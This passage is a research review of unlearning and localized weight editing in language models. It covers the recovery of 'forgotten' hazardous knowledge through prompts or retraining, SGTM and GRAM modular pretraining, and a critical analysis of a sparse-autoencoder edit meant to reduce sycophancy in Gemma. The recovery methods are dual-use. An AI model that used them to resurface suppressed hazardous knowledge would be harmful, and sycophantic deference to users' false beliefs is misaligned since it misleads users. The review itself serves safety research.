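Relearning and changes to neurons both require access to the model's weights, or at least permission to train them, but prompting doesn't. *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, a controlled study from Microsoft Research (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts gave different results.

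eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) put the recovery rate at "up to 84.3% of tests" and credited researchers at Microsoft and UMass. This is a press figure for the most successful case, so it shouldn't be read as a typical rate. It means little without the model, the unlearning method and the type of prompt that produced it. It also isn't comparable with Deeb and Roger's 88%, which is a share of the original accuracy and comes from further training.

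### When suppression is enough

Suppression can still be useful because most people who use a hosted model can only send it text. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, RMU and TAR resisted altered prompts, while a method called ELM did not. Shone and Dunlap found late suppression in TAR models, so an edit can leave the knowledge in place and still keep it from these users.

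Suppression may help a provider spot misuse. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors a model by analysing the weights that further training has changed. On edited models it detected 91% of queries about the unlearned content, with few false alarms. A provider could block the flagged queries or pass them to a reviewer.

This protection ends when someone can change the weights. Anyone can do so with an openly published model, and customers have some of the same ability when a provider lets them fine-tune a hosted model. Research has found that harmless training on unrelated tasks can unintentionally bring back suppressed information. A developer might also restore a disposition such as sycophancy by accident in the next round of training, though few people would do so deliberately.

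Some localised edits resist relearning better than others. RepSelect resisted it better than its baselines, and in one of Guo and colleagues' tests, fact-lookup edits did better than edits guided by causal tracing. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports robust removal of WMDP facts with a forerunner of RepSelect. These results suggest that not every edit is superficial, but each depends on the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack might recover more.

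Shone and Dunlap doubt that a finished model can fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was not in the forget set. They also suspect that a method that really erased hazardous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because it would damage related harmless knowledge. If so, a benchmark that rewards a low WMDP score and a steady MMLU score favours methods that only hide knowledge. They suggest separating hazardous knowledge from the rest during training.

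### Selective gradient masking

The localisation methods for masked edits search for weights that already carry a behaviour. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve the weights in advance. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject. A classifier sorts the training text, and the label decides which weights take part:

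| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Harmless text has already taught the general weights to work without them.

An alternative is to filter hazardous documents out of the training data, but the model then learns from every hazardous document that the classifier misses. SGTM reduces this problem through an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject activates them and mostly updates them, even though it can still change the general weights.

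Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was about 0.7%, which is 965,000 divided by 144 million. With filtering it would be 100% by definition, because the model would train normally on all the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

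A more realistic experiment tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped articles labelled as biology and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the SGTM model predicted biology text worst. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

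| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models are a useful baseline for any relearning test because they show how long a model takes to learn biology when it has seen little of it. Compared with them, RMU removed very little here. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter is less certain, because the SGTM model was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

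SGTM slows training on general knowledge, and the paper gives two figures for the extra compute needed, 5% and 6%. The models were also too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP benchmark, so all the evidence comes from how well they predict text. No removal method prevents a user from putting the missing information into the prompt.

### GRAM

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) adds a small module of neurons to every MLP layer for each hazardous subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the text. Training updates the module more often than the general weights, which are sometimes frozen. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so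 that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present. Deleting a module removes the model's knowledge of that subject, and a provider could keep the virology module for an approved laboratory.

Roland and colleagues measure removal with the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model had completed when it reached the same loss as the model being tested. A model with a ratio of 0.5 on virology predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

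The main experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text plus about 40 million from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. GRAM removed subjects nearly as well as filtering them out of the training data, and kept general performance close to that of the ordinary model. Further training on the removed subjects restored little of what had been removed. MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, lost almost all its effect under the same further training. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five combinations of subjects in the test, while GRAM needed one.

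The gap between the models' general ability and their ability in the subjects removed from them widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. Roland and colleagues filtered the training data, then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each hazardous subject. GRAM did better when several modules had to work together, because combining adapters lowered performance in every subject. It also did better when half the training data had no labels, removing more than filtering did.

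GRAM has to be set up before training starts, so it can't repair a finished model, and the developer has to choose the subjects in advance. Roland and colleagues have yet to work out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. They also don't know how well GRAM works when labelling errors follow a pattern, as a real classifier's errors usually do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it will. The SGTM and GRAM experiments also leave out dispositions such as sycophancy, which don't come from any particular set of documents.

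## A worked example: reducing sycophancy in two Gemma models

O'Brien and colleagues combine most of the steps described so far in one edit. They used a mask, replacement answers and a KL penalty to train a small part of two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to stop deferring to users' mistaken beliefs. They report that the edit matches or beats earlier methods on four sycophancy benchmarks, but the results in their tables are more mixed. The mask also doesn't select neurons in the usual sense.

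### The prompt pairs

The questions come from three public collections, ELI5, AskHistorians and AmbigQA. O'Brien and colleagues gave Google's Gemini two versions of each question, one plain and one with a false belief added. In their example, the plain version asks what the German Die Brücke artists are associated with, and Gemini answers Expressionism. The second version claims that an expert panel has unanimously settled on Impressionism and asks for an answer in line with that, and Gemini calls the artists Impressionists. They used a language model to check whether each answer was sycophantic.

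Each training example pairs a reworded version of the second prompt with Gemini's answer to the first, so the edited model should learn to say "Expressionism" to a user who insists on Impressionism. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1,200 of the data set's 20,000 prompts to train the probe. By their description, every user in the data who states a belief is wrong, so nothing in the data discourages the model from contradicting everyone.

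### The sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction among the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define theirs as

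$$f(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of its columns, which hold one direction per feature. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

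where the last term counts the features that are not zero. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each activation accurately with only a few features, and these often correspond to something a person can recognise. In Gemma-2-2B, *x* has 2,304 entries and the smallest autoencoders have 16,384 features.

Training autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues used the published Gemma Scope autoencoders for MLP layers. They write that they encoded the input to each MLP, but Lieberum and colleagues trained these autoencoders on MLP outputs. If O'Brien and colleagues did encode the inputs, the features may not mean much. They may instead have encoded the outputs and described this step inaccurately.

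### The probe

For each prompt-answer pair, O'Brien and colleagues recorded the highest strength each feature reached. They joined these values from several layers and trained one linear probe on them to separate sycophantic pairs from the others. Training on all the layers together makes the probe's weights comparable between layers, so a layer that matters more can supply more of the mask.

The paper contradicts itself about this stage. In one passage it reports that the probe is 93–100% accurate on autoencoder features and 100% accurate on raw activations, but elsewhere it gives these figures as about 80% and 60%. O'Brien and colleagues also describe searching the last 30% of the layers, yet the nine they chose in Gemma-2-2B range from layer 5 to layer 24 of 26, and most are in the first two thirds of the model.

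A more serious problem is that the two classes differ in the prompt as well as the answer. A probe could separate them by detecting that the user has stated a belief, whether or not the answer defers to it. Gemini also wrote the answers, so the activations come from Gemma processing sycophantic text rather than generating it. A better test would pair the same prompt, in which the user states a belief, with each of the two answers.

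To get from features back to the model, O'Brien and colleagues decode the probe's weights. If the probe gives feature *j* the weight $w_j$, and $d_j$ is that feature's decoder column, the decoded vector for a layer is

$$v = \sum_j w_j\,d_j$$

If two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, −0.8) and the weights 2 and −1, the decoded vector is (1.2, 1.0, 0.8). All three of its entries are large even though it combines only two features, so a sparse set of features need not give a sparse vector.

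O'Brien and colleagues rank the entries from all chosen layers by absolute size and keep the largest until they account for 20% of the total decoded weight. The resulting mask covers 3.2% of the entries in the 2B model and 2.8% in the 9B model. The entries they checked for one layer barely changed when they trained the probe on different combinations of layers, which suggests that noise has little effect on the ranking. But Eswar and colleagues showed experimentally that a stable ranking can still be a bad one.

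### What the mask selects

For each selected index *i*, O'Brien and colleagues let training change column *i* of the up and gate matrices and row *i* of the down matrix, which together they call a neuron. PyTorch, the usual software for such models, stores a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, so the matrices in Gemma-2-2B have the following layout.

| Unit | Up and gate matrices (9,216 × 2,304) | Down matrix (2,304 × 9,216) | Units per layer |
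|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron | Row | Column | 9,216 |
| Residual-stream coordinate | Column | Row | 2,304 |

By this convention, the mask selects coordinates of the residual stream. The length of the decoded vector also suggests this, because its 2,304 entries are too few to cover the 9,216 hidden neurons. If the matrices were stored the other way round, the mask would select hidden neurons, but only from the first quarter of them.

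Training one coordinate changes how all 9,216 neurons in the layer read that coordinate and what they write to it. The edit is still small. If the 3.2% refers to the nine chosen layers, it covers about 660 coordinates and 18 million of the model's 2.6 billion weights. But it doesn't isolate a few neurons that cause sycophancy. There is also little reason to expect a single coordinate to represent sycophancy, or anything else in particular, because a model could hold the same information in a rotated set of coordinates and give the same answers.

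The autoencoder also supports only part of this mask. Its decoder is trained on the MLP layer's outputs, so it can help select rows of the down matrix, which produce those outputs. It gives no direct reason to choose the matching columns of the up and gate matrices, which process the layer's input and contain two thirds of the trainable weights.

### The loss

The training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{model} + \alpha\,D_{KL} + \beta\,H(p)$$

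The first loss term, cross-entropy on the corrected answers, is the removal term. The second is the usual KL penalty against the frozen copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues don't say which text they compute the penalty on, and they mention no separate retain set. If they used the training prompts, the penalty would partly preserve the sycophancy.

The third term is the entropy of a distribution *p*, presumably the model's next-token predictions:

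$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j\ln p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j\,(\ln p_j + H)$$

Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. With two possible answers, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, a positive β reduces entropy. It raises the logit of any token with a probability above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.72 for the 0.9 to 0.1 split, and lowers the others. A negative β makes the probabilities more even.

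The paper gives no value for α or β, so readers can't tell which of these the training did. It also gives no results with either term left out. The optimiser was AdamW with weight decay, which can shrink the masked weights too unless the implementation prevents it.

### The results

O'Brien and colleagues compared their edit with another that used the same data and layers but chose the mask with a probe on raw activations. NLP, PHIL and POLI are sets of questions about language-technology research, philosophy and politics, in which the user's prompt reveals an opinion. Their scores are the percentage of answers that match that opinion. In the open-ended test, the model chooses between a sycophantic and a neutral reply. The last four rows come from Syco-Bench, where a higher score generally means more sycophancy.

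| Test | 2B: unedited | Autoencoder mask | Raw-activation mask | 9B: unedited | Autoencoder mask | Raw-activation mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 91.26 | 50.00 | 50.32 | 98.59 | 83.36 | 79.88 |
| PHIL | 90.35 | 50.15 | 53.98 | 98.71 | 60.81 | 69.56 |
| POLI | 50.22 | 79.60 | 86.41 | 74.20 | 86.13 | 92.18 |
| Open-ended, sycophantic cases | 37.04 | 37.04 | 44.44 | 33.33 | 44.44 | 29.63 |
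| Open-ended, neutral cases | 69.23 | 61.54 | 53.85 | 69.23 | 69.23 | 69.23 |
| Siding with the user over a friend | −0.28 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 | 2.35 | 4.25 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| Favouring the user's own ideas | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Accepting delusions | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.00 | 3.43 | 2.20 |

Sycophantic answers fell sharply on NLP and PHIL, but they rose on POLI in both models. O'Brien and colleagues list POLI among the tests that improved, which their tables contradict. On Syco-Bench, mirroring fell in both models. The other three scores rose in the 2B model, while only acceptance of delusions got worse in the 9B model.

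The open-ended test has 53 questions, and the percentages fit a split into 27 sycophantic cases and 26 neutral ones. If so, the change from 33.33% to 44.44% comes from three questions, which is too few to mean much.

The choice of mask made less difference than the training. Both masks cut NLP and PHIL scores and raised POLI scores in both models, and neither mask was better throughout. O'Brien and colleagues prefer the autoencoder partly because its features are easier to interpret, but that advantage shrinks if the mask selects coordinates. They didn't test a random mask of the same size. They also didn't train the whole model on the same examples with the same loss, so the results can't show that restricting the edit helped.

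O'Brien and colleagues report no tests of general capability. They claim in the abstract on the NeurIPS site that the edit "avoids distributional shift", but they publish no measurement of it. The missing tests are harder to excuse because they also warn that it is easy to train a few neurons too much and cause catastrophic forgetting.

### What a score of 50% means

A fall from 91% to 50% might mean that the model now answers independently of the user. It might also mean that the model no longer pays attention to the question. Suppose each question has two options, and users favour each option equally often. If the user's support makes the model more likely to choose an option by an amount *s*, then

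$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2}$$

A score of 50% means that *s* is zero on average, so the user's opinion has no overall effect. Reaching 50% is a real change, but several kinds of model would get that score. The next table covers the case where the letters (A) and (B) are balanced too.

| How the model chooses | Agrees with the user | Same answer if the user's view is reversed | Same answer if the letters are swapped |
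|---|---|---|---|
| By its own view of the question | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always (A) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By the user's view | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the first row describes a neutral and competent assistant. O'Brien and colleagues report only agreement, so their results don't distinguish that row from the next two. The unknown β matters because a negative value could push the model towards choosing at random, while a positive one could make it settle firmly on one letter. Both would score 50%.

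The POLI results make it hard to believe that the edit made the 2B model neutral in general. On the assumptions above, the effect of the user's opinion rose from almost nothing to 59 percentage points. If POLI isn't balanced as assumed, a fixed preference for one letter or one kind of answer could explain the rise, and might also explain the scores near 50% on the other two tests. The edit looks bad either way, but swapping the answer letters would help show which explanation is right.

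### Training attention heads instead

One of the baselines was supervised pinpoint tuning, which trains selected attention heads and freezes everything else. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, developed it for a different form of sycophancy. They ask a model a question, reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and check whether it abandons a correct answer. Llama-2-13B abandoned its correct answer 81% of the time.

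They used path patching to find the heads. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agrees, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for an apology over "Yes, I'm sure". About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect. These heads gave about three times as much attention to the user's challenge as other heads did (0.46 against 0.15). *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) also reports that influential heads attend disproportionately to expressions of doubt. O'Brien and colleagues leave all the attention heads unchanged.

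Chen and colleagues trained on conversations in which the model defends a correct answer but apologises for a wrong one and revises it, so a model can't minimise the loss by always defending its answer. These are their results for Llama-2-13B, in percent except for the last column.

| Weights trained | Did not apologise | Kept its correct answer | School mathematics | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
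| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 | 0 |
| All | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 | 0.048 |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 | 0.003 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | not given | not given |
| LoRA on the whole network | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 | not given |

This is better evidence than O'Brien and colleagues offer, because it includes capability tests and a random control. The control also limits what we can conclude about localisation, because random heads achieved 81% of the gain in keeping correct answers. Most of that improvement therefore came from the training data, not the choice of heads. LoRA preserved mathematical ability at least as well as the selected heads did, without any localisation.

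When O'Brien and colleagues applied pinpoint tuning to 48 heads in each Gemma model, the NLP, PHIL and POLI scores barely changed. This is weak evidence about whether attention heads or MLPs are the better place to edit, because they trained the heads on "Are you sure?" data generated with a Llama model, but trained their own edit on examples of users with false beliefs. Chen and colleagues also found small changes when they ran the same three tests on Llama-2-13B. Pinpoint tuning lowered NLP from 85.7% to 84.0%, PHIL from 95.0% to 94.1% and POLI from 70.1% to 66.3%. Chen and colleagues take these falls as a sign that the training generalises, but none is larger than 4 points. The head counts are also hard to compare across models, because 64 heads are only 4% of the total in Llama-2-13B, while 48 are 23% of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B.

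### Doubling ten neurons

An edit that does target hidden neurons comes from Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*. They score each neuron *n* by

$$I_n = (d_F\cdot W_{down}[:,n])\;\Delta a_n$$

Here $W_{down}[:,n]$ is the neuron's column of the down matrix, which determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The vector $d_F$ points from "Yes" towards "No" in the model's output, and $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between a prompt with a true premise and one with a false premise. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the falsehood and influences the first word of the answer. The ranking requires two forward passes per prompt and no training.

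They then doubled the output of ten neurons in Qwen3-4B. On 50 prompts with a wrong premise that they had not used to find the neurons, the model corrected the user 72% of the time, up from 44%. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 9 to 47 points if we treat the two scores as independent. On 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, the rate rose from 49% to 63%, and in the smaller Qwen3.5-2B it rose from 52% to 88%. Multiplying the output by five instead of two made the answers less coherent.

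Doubling these neurons may make another form of sycophancy worse. In Qwen3.5-2B, switching off 20 neurons stopped the model from abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, which it had done on 36.7% of 30 questions. But switching off ten of the neurons also cut its correction of false premises from 51.5% to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever has just been said. Second-guessing helps the model correct a user's false premise, but it also leads the model to abandon its own correct answers. They report no test in their main results of whether doubling the neurons makes a model give in more often when challenged.

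The neurons also control the start of an answer more than its content. When asked whether the capital of France is London, the model with ten neurons switched off first agreed, then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. A test that looks only at the first word or the chosen letter would count this answer as sycophantic, although most of it is correct. NLP, PHIL and POLI have the same weakness.

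Researchers also disagree about how widely sycophancy is spread through a model. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models to the main direction of one MLP matrix, and reduces it without training by shrinking that direction. O'Brien and colleagues edited nine layers in one Gemma model and eleven in the other. Like them, Noël measures sycophancy by forced choice, so his edit needs the same checks as theirs.

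### Tests that would settle whether the edit was clean

Anyone with the edited Gemma models could run most of these tests without further training. The fourth and fifth require repeating the edit, preferably with at least three random seeds.

| Test | What a clean edit would show |
|---|---|
| Opinion questions with the user's view reversed or left out, and with the letters swapped | The same answer in every version |
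| Factual questions from users who are right, wrong or silent about the answer | Similar accuracy in all three cases |
| "Are you sure?" after correct and incorrect answers | The model keeps the correct answers and revises the others |
| The same training on random coordinates, on real hidden neurons and on all weights | Less collateral damage from the chosen mask for the same fall in sycophancy |
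| The same training with α or β set to zero, and with β of either sign | A benefit from each term, and no drift towards random or fixed answers |
| The side-effect tests described earlier, including written answers and KL divergence | No loss beyond a limit set in advance |
| A comparison of every weight with the frozen copy | No change outside the mask |
| A little retraining on flattery in one subject | No return of flattery in other subjects |

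The first test should come before the others because it takes little work and could make them unnecessary. If swapping the letters changes the edited model's answers, the scores near 50% are not evidence of neutrality.
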